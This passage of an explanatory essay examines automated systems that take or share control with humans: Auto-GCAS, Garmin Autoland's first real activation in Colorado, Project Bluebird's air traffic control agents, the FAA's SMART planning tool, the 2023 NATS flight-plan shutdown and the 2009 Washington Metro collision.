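AFRL credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, in which the latest save was in July 2020, was ten aircraft and 11 pilots. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that one of the survivors was a foreign trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16. These counts are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because the system acts so late that the pilot would have had almost no time to recover.

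The official counts cover only saves, and a full assessment would also count needless activations. LeClair and colleagues, whose team had tested Auto-GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, write that some of these are to be expected in military flying. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust in the system. They also warn that pilots may trust it too much and fly closer to the ground because they expect the computer to step in. The arrowheads could encourage this by showing how much margin remains.

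The US military is still extending the system to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

### Garmin Autoland

In October 1999, a Learjet lost cabin pressure over the United States and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the crash directly inspired Autoland, Garmin's emergency landing system. The FAA first certified the system in 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

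Anyone aboard can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start by itself in three situations.

| Trigger | What happens before Autoland takes over |
|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | A delay of up to ten seconds, depending on the aircraft |
| The cabin loses pressure | Emergency Descent Mode, a separate function, turns the aircraft and descends, by default to 15,000 feet |
| The aircraft flies erratically | The autopilot levels the aircraft, and the computer checks whether the pilot responds |
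| The pilot does nothing for a long time | The computer prompts the pilot repeatedly |

When Autoland activates automatically, the pilot normally has two minutes to cancel it, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* also describes a check for a response after the emergency descent, with Autoland taking over if there is no input. The computer therefore infers from a lack of input that the pilot is incapacitated.

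Once active, Autoland proceeds as follows.

1. It sets the transponder to 7700, the code for an emergency, and broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz.
2. It flies straight for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, so that controllers can move other traffic.
3. It ranks airports within 200 nautical miles or the aircraft's remaining range, whichever is less. The ranking takes account of runway size, wind, weather, terrain and other factors.
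4. It announces "pilot incapacitation", the chosen airport and runway, and the time remaining.
5. It flies a satellite-guided approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and, on most types, shuts down the engines.

A pilot on board can cancel Autoland at any point by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel. Cancelling would be dangerous for passengers who cannot fly, so Garmin designed the screens to discourage them from doing it.

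The system cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or respond to a TCAS advisory. It may land against the flow of traffic, and some software versions may select a closed runway. If something is blocking the runway, the system lands anyway because it cannot break off an approach.

#### Why regulators accepted less reliability

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but their systems need two or three copies of key equipment and suitable ground aids at the airport. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting airliner reliability targets would have put Garmin's Autoland out of reach for much of the small-aircraft fleet. Garmin argued for lower standards because the system would act only once the crew could no longer fly the plane, and US and European regulators generally agreed. Straub declined to say which requirements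 they relaxed.

The argument is sound for passengers with an unconscious pilot, but it does not carry over to a capable crew. If Autoland crashed once in 1,000 landings (an invented figure), passengers who would otherwise almost certainly die would be far safer with it. A healthy crew with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in the same emergency would make the flight ten times more dangerous by leaving Autoland on. But if ice, mountains and lack of oxygen had raised the crew's own risk to 1 in 100, leaving it on would make the flight ten times safer.

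### Colorado, 20 December 2025

Autoland's first real emergency was a kind that its safety case had left out. Buffalo River Aviation was moving a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop it operated, from Aspen to another airport with two pilots and no passengers on board. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only that February.

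As the King Air climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. According to the operator, the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reconstructs the arrival from recordings and a witness's account. A nearby pilot heard the automatic broadcasts on the emergency frequency, then heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. On the tower frequency, the synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, and later cleared the King Air to land on any runway "if you can hear me". The aircraft flew a wide circle, landed safely and stopped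 on the runway, and the airport closed to other traffic.

One of the pilots had been trying to talk by radio. In another recording, he explained that the crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and someone replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. Garmin had designed the radio controls for passengers and gave less thought to the needs of a conscious pilot.

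#### The operator's reasons

Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots decided to leave the system on and monitor it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The reasons he gave were cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. He also cited the US rule that lets a pilot in command break other rules as far as an emergency requires.

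That rule matters because the aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that pilots may also activate it when partly incapacitated. In *Emergency Autoland*, written for the European regulator EASA, Franklin (2021) advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. Townsley's defence therefore depends on whether the emergency required the crew to leave Autoland on. Two pilots with working oxygen would normally have a checklist and the skill to fly the descent themselves.

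#### The criticism

Much of the criticism came from other pilots online. One comment under AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over* accused the crew of risking lives instead of following the normal procedure for lost pressure. A reader replying to Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, made a more useful objection. He argued that the crew could have descended almost immediately by flying west or north-west from Aspen, where the ground falls away. Autoland instead crossed the mountains, holding 18,000 feet for ten minutes with an unpressurised cabin, and then took six more minutes to reach 10,000 feet.

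If those figures are right, the route was a poor choice for people who needed thicker air, though their masks made it survivable. The reader accepted that it could be sensible to turn on Autoland in case the pilots fainted. But he suggested that the crew may have been incapacitated in another sense, by fear and poor training. Nothing published about the flight supports that suggestion, and The Air Current reported that the pilots had not spoken publicly.

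The Air Current also found that the manual did not say that Autoland cannot break off a landing, and it could not establish that any operator had formal training for pilots supervising the system. The crew may therefore have been ready to take over without knowing one of the main situations that would require it.

#### The investigations

*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reported that the FAA was investigating and that the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since. Garmin has said that the system performed as expected and that the company is "learning from this event", as quoted in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

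One good landing proves that the system can work outside a test, but it is too few to estimate how often the system fails. The best precedent for the crew's choice is the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Pilots criticised others for using it when they might have landed normally, but Cirrus now credits it with saving 270 lives. A rule against using an emergency system early can also make pilots hesitate when they need it.

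### The argument from incapacity

Taking control from a person normally requires their agreement. An unconscious pilot can neither agree nor refuse, but would almost certainly want to survive, so a machine may act on that presumed wish. Doctors use the same reasoning to treat an unconscious patient, until the patient wakes up and can decide.

The better justification for Auto-GCAS is that there is no time to ask the pilot, who has agreed in advance by flying with the system switched on. Incapacitation is a weaker justification because the system does not check for it and also takes over from a conscious pilot who is looking at the wrong thing. The limit on unwanted activations makes the pilot's agreement more credible, since engineers based the moment of activation on pilots' own judgement of when they would pull up. The system also returns control before anyone could reasonably want to discuss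 the takeover.

Autoland can stay in control for much longer, so the reason for its takeover can cease to apply during the flight. In Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure and no pilot intervened, there was some reason to presume that the pilots were incapacitated. Once they were breathing oxygen and able to fly, only their consent could justify leaving Autoland in control.

Leaving a machine on can be a human decision, just as a captain can decide to let a first officer continue an approach. It is a decision only if the person knows that the machine is in control, knows how to stop it, and has time to consider doing so. By the operator's account, the crew met all three conditions. The system activated itself, but the pilots then chose to leave it on for the rest of the flight and could give reasons for that choice.

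The crew's choice was constrained, however, because they could not have a normal radio without giving up the automatic landing, and nobody had told them everything the system could not do. They also could not be sure of their own judgement, because lack of oxygen can impair thinking without the person noticing. That is a good reason to leave Autoland on at first, in case the masks are not working, but it weakens the longer both pilots stay alert.

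The computer treated the crew's inaction as incapacity, while the operator described it as a deliberate decision, and controllers had only the computer's version. A button that let a conscious crew confirm they were monitoring the landing would resolve this. Pressing it could correct the broadcast and release the radio. If the crew later stopped responding, the system could again presume they were incapacitated.

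## Air traffic control: AI agents, planning software and an automatic shutdown

While Autoland flew the King Air towards its landing near Denver, a controller had to keep other aircraft out of its way. This minute-to-minute work of keeping aircraft apart is called tactical control. Each controller looks after a block of airspace, called a sector, and tells the aircraft in it when to turn, climb or descend. In cruising airspace, any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

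Planning is a separate task, in which traffic managers change routes and departure times hours or days ahead to keep the number of flights within what sectors and airports can handle. The collision at Überlingen was a tactical failure, in which the controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before impact. A planning error usually causes only delays and extra fuel use, but it can also send more aircraft into a sector than its controller can safely handle.

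| Task | Time available | What computers do today | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical control | Seconds to minutes | Predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts | The sector's controller |
| Planning | Hours to days | Forecast traffic and, in some systems, recommend changes | Traffic managers |
| Reading flight plans | Up to a few hours | Extract each flight's route and pass it to the controllers' systems | The software, unless it stops |

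*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in operation makes tactical decisions for controllers, despite more than 50 years of research. Existing tools flag conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them. The closest to an exception is ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype that relies on rules of thumb and has not entered operation.

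### Project Bluebird

Britain's Project Bluebird develops agents for tactical control and tests them in simulation. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main air traffic control company.

#### A digital twin of London's airspace

A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that engineers update with data from that system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. This airspace has 32 basic sectors, which the centre combines into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. The researchers can use records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions, flight plans and controllers' instructions.

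To test an agent, they give it one or more sectors. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin simulates it so that it can respond to instructions, which a simulated pilot carries out after a realistic delay. The agent receives a wind forecast, but the aircraft fly in a slightly different wind that the agent cannot observe.

Two aircraft of the same type rarely climb or descend in the same way, because weights, airline procedures and pilots differ. The twin therefore draws each flight's performance at random from a range that a machine-learning model found in past flights, and a physical model rules out impossible values. The machine-learning model can also give a single best prediction. For Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in 2019, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, while the industry's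 standard model had an average error of 1,009.

That is a large improvement, but an agent still cannot rely on predictions alone to keep aircraft apart. An aircraft that descended 566 feet per minute more slowly than predicted would be more than 1,100 feet too high after two minutes, which exceeds the vertical separation.

#### Hawk and Falcon

The project has built five mature agents, including some that learn by trial and error. The two with published exam results, Hawk and Falcon, do not learn.

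Hawk follows fixed rules, which its developers took from interviews with controllers, instructors' comments and training material. Its main rules resolve conflicts, for example by turning two aircraft away from each other so that one can climb past the other's height. Other rules shorten routes and reduce the time an aircraft spends below its cruising height.

Falcon searches for a plan by representing each aircraft's path as a series of points, each with a height, and generating many random variations. It scores these for safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft leaves the sector as agreed. It then concentrates the search around the best variations and repeats.

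#### An exam for machines

New NATS controllers take a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an exam with exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues adapted this exam for machines. An agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches and grades it on a four-point scale. A separate assessor then reads the instructors' reports and decides whether each of four competencies is satisfactory. An agent passes only if all four are.

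- **Safety:** keeping aircraft apart, and giving instructions that would keep them apart even if no more followed.
- **Controlling:** giving accurate and timely instructions that suit the aircraft's performance.
- **Planning:** foreseeing conflicts inside the sector and preparing for them, which is narrower than the planning of traffic across a country.
- **Coordination:** handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

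The human course also covers communication and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes. The researchers left both out, and the agents send instructions through a software link instead of by radio. Missed radio messages contributed to the collisions at Überlingen and Washington, so even an agent with a full pass would have shown only some of the skills a controller needs.

Grades from human instructors are useful only if different instructors give similar ones. To check this, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs performed by trainees or agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A related measure, Kendall's W, was 0.64, which with seven instructors implies nearly the same average correlation, 0.58. Both measures were clearly higher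 than with randomly shuffled grades.

Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but "moderate" seems fairer. The grades reflect real differences in performance, though a borderline result could depend on which instructor graded it. The instructors agreed as closely about agents as about trainees, which is more reassuring, because agents might have controlled traffic in ways that instructors found hard to judge.

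#### The results

| Agent and exam date | Competencies judged satisfactory | Competencies judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach their agreed exit heights, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. Falcon did better here because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement of every plan. But it chose highly efficient paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach.

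The developers then changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position in advance and give more weight to exit heights. In August, every aircraft left at the right height.

Both agents failed Safety, although neither broke the minimum separation in the runs the assessors describe. The exam requires them to ensure separation, meaning that aircraft would stay apart even if they received no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another, climbing to 35,000, will cross its path. A controller could approve the whole climb and plan to turn one of them later, but the aircraft might collide if the radio failed before the turn. It would be safer to tell the climbing aircraft to stop at 29,000 feet until the paths have crossed. The assessor found that Hawk had failed to ensure separation in six cases and had given one unsafe instruction.

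Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. It is close by number of competencies, but the one it lacks is the most important, and the exam comes from the start of a controller's training. The evidence of progress also rests on three runs in each round. If the instructors used the same three exercises both times, as seems likely, the August grades partly measure how well the developers responded to comments on those exercises.

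*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent, Mallard, that is meant to deal with this weakness. Mallard also follows rules, but it is designed to simulate each manoeuvre in the digital twin before ordering it. The simulations include different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of communication. If a manoeuvre creates a new conflict, Mallard tries another until it finds a plan that keeps every aircraft apart.

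Mallard makes this search manageable by assuming that aircraft fly along fixed GPS lanes. An aircraft that can take any heading in steps of 5 degrees and any of 20 heights has 1,440 options, so a pair has about two million combinations. If each aircraft instead has a choice of two lanes and the same 20 heights, a pair has only 1,600. Kent and colleagues have so far tested Mallard only in simplified scenarios. They also test it in the same twin it uses to check its plans, so an error in the twin could mislead both the agent and its testers.

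#### The shadow trial

Real traffic would help to expose such errors. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, write that the project aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector, in which an agent makes decisions from live data but nobody carries them out. The project planned the trial for 2026 but does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the trial took place. Keane and colleagues describe the necessary data link as still in development, while Pepper and colleagues, in another of the project's papers, describe a live feed as available.

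A shadow trial is also limited to testing how an agent first responds to real traffic. If the agent chooses a turn that the human controller does not order, the real aircraft flies straight on, and the agent makes its next decision in a situation that its own choice would not have produced. Researchers still need the simulation to find out what the agent's decisions would have led to.

In live use, these agents would select and carry out actions while a human kept some power to override them. Pepper and colleagues call certified use a significant long-term challenge. They see nearer-term uses in training controllers and testing new tools, where an agent's mistakes cannot endanger an aircraft.

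### SMART: planning software in the United States

AI has entered planning much faster than tactical control. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a new system that uses AI to predict traffic and identify conflicts between flights before they depart. The system recommends routes and departure times, and updates its advice during the day. The fact sheet doesn't specify which AI methods the system uses. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

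#### From contract to national use

The Air Current revealed the project in April 2026, when Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. On June 22, the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced that Air Space Intelligence had won. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years and also covers a new technical backbone for the FAA's Command Center in Virginia, which manages traffic flows across the country.

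The FAA began using SMART on September 21, three months after the announcement, for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. In June, the FAA planned to start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Accounts of the launch do not mention that limit, so it is unclear whether the FAA kept it.

Just before the launch, Kavi and Demirjian (2026) reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that the FAA expected nationwide use by 2028. On November 10, the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres.

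Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that only 50 days had passed since the launch, although the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation. If the evaluation began at launch, it would have run until December 20. A limited start makes sense for new software, but it loses much of its value if expansion comes before the evaluation ends.

The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The published figures do not include how many recommendations managers rejected or whether the changes delayed other flights. These early results are encouraging but too limited to show how the software would perform on a day of severe storms across several regions.

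#### The critics

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on October 9 to pause SMART. In a letter published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had also heard that some front-line staff learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. They wanted an answer by October 19, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training, and House Democrats asked again two weeks later, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

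The letter also cites recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI. This argument is weaker because the incident the letter names involved a general-purpose model acting on outside computer systems, whereas SMART makes recommendations to traffic managers. The complaint about missing test reports would apply to any new planning software.

Critics say the project will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The FAA's previous modernisation programme, NextGen, cost about $36 billion and delivered about 16% of its expected benefits, according to federal watchdog reports cited in Fox News' *AI air traffic system promises fewer flight delays*.

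Supporters reply that SMART does not separate aircraft. E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that two of the three competing companies said the project would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions. The president of the controllers' union has described it as planning before the day begins. Airline experience also counts in its favour. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines already use the company's software as a decision aid.

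These are good reasons to demand less proof of SMART than of an agent like Hawk, but planning errors can still affect safety. If a wrong forecast sends dozens of flights around a storm and through the same sector, that sector's controller has to keep them all apart. A national system can also repeat one mistake across many airlines at once, whereas an airline's dispatchers change only their own flights.

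#### When a recommendation becomes a decision

A SMART recommendation passes through several hands, according to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*.

1. FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the software's output and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center.
2. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

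Formally, this is advice, and nothing changes until a person agrees. People also have hours to think, while the crews at Überlingen had half a minute. But their agreement is a real decision only if they can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, and nobody can check all of that by hand. Bainbridge's objection to having people monitor a computer that outperforms them also applies here.

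Several reviewers help only if they check different things. Suppose each of three reviewers catches half of the bad recommendations. If their checks are independent, one in eight gets through, but if all three look at the same forecast on the same screen and miss the same errors, half get through. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the others are there.

A manager will probably also accept most recommendations if accepting one takes a click but refusing one requires a justification to the Command Center. The recommendations are then decisions in practice, even though the manager must still formally approve them.

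A high acceptance rate does not prove that this has happened, because the advice may be good. The FAA could find out by inserting bad recommendations into a simulation and counting how many the managers reject. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA staff must review the software's recommendations, but this requirement does not establish how well they can do it.

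### The British shutdown of August 28, 2023

On a public holiday in August 2023, fixed-rule software at NATS shut itself down because it could not interpret one valid flight plan. The software read incoming plans and passed the British part of each route to the controllers' systems. NATS's investigation and the final report of an independent review, which the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned and published in November 2024, explain the failure.

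#### One plan, two places called DVL

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. It contained the airline's description of the route and a fuller list of waypoints that Eurocontrol's central system had added. Waypoints are named positions that aircraft navigate by, and some waypoints in different parts of the world share a name.

1. At 8:32 a.m., the NATS software received the plan and used the fuller list to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace.
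2. It looked for the same two points in the airline's shorter description. The entry point was there, but the exit point was not, which the rules allow.
3. It therefore searched for the next point after the exit, which was also missing, and then for the one after that. This was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France.
4. The shorter description did contain DVL, but there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota, which the flight would pass long before it reached Britain.
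5. The software now had a British section that ended before it began. It had no rule for this situation, so it recorded a critical error and stopped.
6. The backup computer took over, read the same plan with the same software, and stopped as well.

All this took less than 20 seconds. The backup's separate hardware and power supply would have protected NATS against a broken computer or a power cut, but both computers ran the same program and so had the same flaw.

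#### Four hours to prevent the disruption

Controllers still had radar, radio and about four hours of flight data already in their systems. Nobody in the air was in immediate danger, and if engineers had restarted the software within those four hours, most passengers might not have noticed.

The senior engineer on call was working from home and could not complete the restart remotely. The engineer took about an hour and a half to reach the site, and login problems caused further delay. NATS asked the software's manufacturer, Frequentis, for help only after more than four hours. Meanwhile, staff entered flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, far below normal demand, so NATS had to restrict traffic. The software returned to service in the afternoon, and NATS lifted the last restrictions shortly after 6 p.m.

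The review estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 faced delays of more than three hours. The failure also left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, so disruption continued for days.

#### The harm of stopping

The designers had good reason to make the software stop, because a program in an unforeseen state may produce false data, and a controller who sees a false route on the screen could make a dangerous decision. The shutdown prevented this, and traffic restrictions then kept the number of aircraft within what controllers could handle, so the response worked if judged only by the risk of collision.

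The software should not have shut down completely. The harm of a needless activation (F in the activation rule) was enormous, because the shutdown blocked every later plan as well as the faulty one. The software could have set aside the plan it could not interpret, alerted a person and continued with the next. At worst, one flight would have needed a manual entry or a delay. A complete shutdown would have made sense if many plans had failed in a row, since that would suggest a fault in the software or its data.

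Testing alone was unlikely to reveal the problem. The software had handled more than 15 million plans over five years, and the failure required a duplicate name, a missing exit point and a particular order of waypoints all at once. Nobody would have needed to foresee that combination to write a rule for setting aside plans that the software cannot interpret. NATS first added a filter to catch such plans, and Frequentis then changed the software.

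An agent in tactical control would need an even more careful way of stopping. If Hawk shut itself down in a busy sector, a human would have to take over within minutes, without four hours of stored data to rely on. The safety of that handover would depend largely on the instructions Hawk had already given. If each one ensured separation, the aircraft would stay apart while the controller assessed the situation. Mallard's simulated 15-minute loss of communication tests for this standard, which Hawk has not yet met.

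## Automatic train control and routing: the 2009 Washington Metro collision

A train can usually stop without danger, so railway engineers build automatic control systems that stop trains whenever information is missing. On June 22, 2009, a system designed this way on the Washington Metro sent one train at speed into the back of another, killing nine people. Metro's automatic control systems all followed fixed rules.

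### The layers of railway automation

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes Metro's equipment, which engineers designed in the early 1970s to run trains with little help from the operator in the cab. The equipment's functions fall into five layers.

| Layer | What it does | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Train detection | Reports whether each section of track is occupied | Technicians can take a faulty section out of service |
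| Interlocking | Refuses conflicting routes and locks the track switches along an approved one | Controllers can request a different route |
| Automatic train protection | Sends each train a maximum speed, down to zero | The control centre cannot alter the speed, and operators may cut the protection out only when equipment fails |
| Automatic driving | Starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at platforms | The operator can brake or drive by hand |
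| Automatic route setting | Chooses routes and adjusts the schedule | Controllers can set routes themselves |

Every other layer depends on train detection. Metro had about 3,000 track sections, between 39 and 1,565 feet long, each with its own track circuit.

1. A transmitter sends a coded signal into the rails at one end of the section.
2. If the section is empty, a receiver at the other end picks up the signal and energises a relay, an electrical switch. An energised relay means "vacant".
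3. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal. The relay drops, which means "occupied".
4. Train protection uses these reports to calculate a safe speed for the train behind, and transmits it through the rails.

A broken wire or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, so these common faults make an empty track appear occupied and stop trains needlessly. Engineers call this design fail-safe. As a further precaution, a train that receives no speed command treats its speed limit as zero.

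In automatic mode, a new speed command is enough to start a stationary train. The operator gives no order at that moment and may not know why the command changed.

### Two trains at a junction

Suppose two lines merge at a junction, and each train occupies it for two minutes. Train A carries 100 passengers and arrives at 8:00:00. Train B carries 600 and arrives 30 seconds later.

- If A goes first, B waits 1.5 minutes, which costs 600 × 1.5 = **900** passenger-minutes.
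- If B goes first, A waits 2.5 minutes, which costs 100 × 2.5 = **250** passenger-minutes.

Software that serves trains in order of arrival would choose A, while software that minimises passenger delay would hold A and choose B. Either way, the software can only request a route. The interlocking checks that the junction is vacant and that no conflicting route is set, then moves and locks the switches. The train can receive permission to proceed only after the switches are locked. If the software requests both routes at once, the interlocking grants one and refuses the other until the first train has cleared the junction.

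A poor choice therefore adds 650 passenger-minutes of delay but cannot cause a collision, whether the software follows fixed rules or has learned to choose routes. This protection fails if A is standing on the junction while the track circuit shows the junction as vacant. The interlocking then detects no conflict and approves B's route.

Both kinds of error occurred near Metro's Rosslyn station on June 7, 2005. The equipment that identified trains and set their routes had failed, so a controller was setting routes by hand and sent a train the wrong way. The mistake caused a queue of trains but no danger. One train in the queue then stopped on a section whose track circuit failed to detect it, and the train behind received permission to proceed. Its operator saw the stopped train and braked, stopping about 50 feet short. When the queue moved up, the second train stopped on the same section,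 and a third operator stopped about 20 feet behind it. Both operators had been running their trains in automatic mode.

### Fort Totten, June 22, 2009

Four years later, during the evening rush hour, train 214 was following another train towards Fort Totten station on the Red Line. Train 112 was behind train 214, and both had six cars. The operator of train 214 was driving by hand, against Metro's rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop at the right place on the platform. Train 112 was in automatic mode.

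| Time | Train 214, ahead | Train 112, behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56:41 p.m. | Moving slowly because of the train in front | Speed command drops from 55 mph to zero, and the train brakes |
| About 4:57:03 | Still moving | Stops |
| 4:57:20 | Standing on a section that reports "vacant" | Speed command returns to 55 mph, and the train accelerates |
| About 4:58:08 | Struck from behind | Hits train 214 at about 49 mph |

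The track circuit under train 214 had failed to detect almost every train for five days. Trains received no speed command there, so they began to brake, but most were moving fast enough to coast onto the next section, where detection resumed. Train 214 entered at about 25 mph, although it was allowed to go 45, and stopped before reaching the next section. The train was about 450 feet long and the section was 738 feet, so the whole train fit inside.

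The default to zero speed, which engineers had added as a safety measure, stopped the train in the one place where the system could not detect it. A stopped train is safe only if the equipment controlling other trains records its position correctly.

#### Could the operator have stopped?

A passenger on train 112 recalled that during the brief stop, the operator announced that there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly. When the speed command returned, it was natural to conclude that the other train had gone.

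The track curved to the right, and a fence limited the view. In tests after the accident, the rear of the stopped train came partly into view at about 1,180 feet and fully into view at 470 feet. The NTSB calculated that emergency braking at 470 feet would still have resulted in a collision at about 24 mph, and that waiting three more seconds would have raised the speed to 44 mph. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed. They concluded that the operator, who died in the collision, did not have enough time to stop once the other train was in full view.

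The operator had slightly more opportunity to stop when the train ahead first came partly into view. The 24 mph figure implies a stopping distance of roughly 600 feet, so braking within about seven seconds of that point could have prevented the collision. But the operator would have had to recognise, while on a curve, that the partly visible train was stationary and that the 55 mph speed command just received was wrong. Trains regularly ran close together at rush hour. The two operators at Rosslyn stopped in time, but designers could not count on every operator doing so.

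### The false signal

The fault was parasitic oscillation, an unwanted electrical signal that an amplifier produces in addition to its intended output. Transistors in the track circuit's transmitter produced short pulses that travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver. The pulses bypassed the rails, so a train's wheels could not divert them. Because they occurred only while the transmitter was sending, they had the same rhythm as the real signal, so the receiver accepted them and energised the relay.

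The trouble began on June 17, when a crew replaced one of the devices that connect the circuit to the rails. To make the circuit work with the new part, the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. In later tests, the oscillation kept the circuit from detecting trains at 55% power but not at 30% or 60%. Some technicians suspected the new part because it came from a different manufacturer, but the NTSB found the same oscillation in many circuits that used only the original manufacturer's equipment. Metro tested 1,482 circuits late in 2009 and found the oscillation in both the transmitter and receiver modules of 82, though it was strong enough to need correction in only eight.

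The fail-safe design protected against a missing signal but not against a false signal that resembled a valid one. A 1980 study of possible failures had identified events that could lead to collisions, but it had not examined how the track circuits might fail. The manufacturer's recommended maintenance tests would not have revealed the oscillation.

Speed commands were also calculated from only the current track reports, so when train 214 disappeared from those reports between two stations, the equipment treated the track as clear. A train cannot leave one section of track without entering another, so comparing the reports with those from a few seconds earlier would have exposed the error.

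### Warnings among 8,000 alarms

Metro's control-centre software compared reports over time and produced an alarm when a section wrongly appeared vacant or occupied. But it produced about 8,000 of these alarms a week, an average of one every 76 seconds. Metro had classed them as minor, so the software removed each message after a minute if nobody responded. If all trace of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train from the display without an alarm, because false "ghost" trains were common.

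The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger. Better software would have helped, and so would ordinary repairs, because about 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

People also missed more specific warnings.

- **The repair order.** The crew that replaced the part reported that the circuit was switching between vacant and occupied with no train present. Metro opened a work order that morning, and nobody acted on it before the collision.
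- **The safety test.** Technicians check a circuit by placing a wire across the rails to imitate a train. After Rosslyn, Metro had instructed them to do this in the middle of the section as well as near the transmitter, because a faulty circuit could pass at the ends and fail in the middle. None of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew of the instruction. A second crew tested the Fort Totten circuit only near the transmitter, and it passed.
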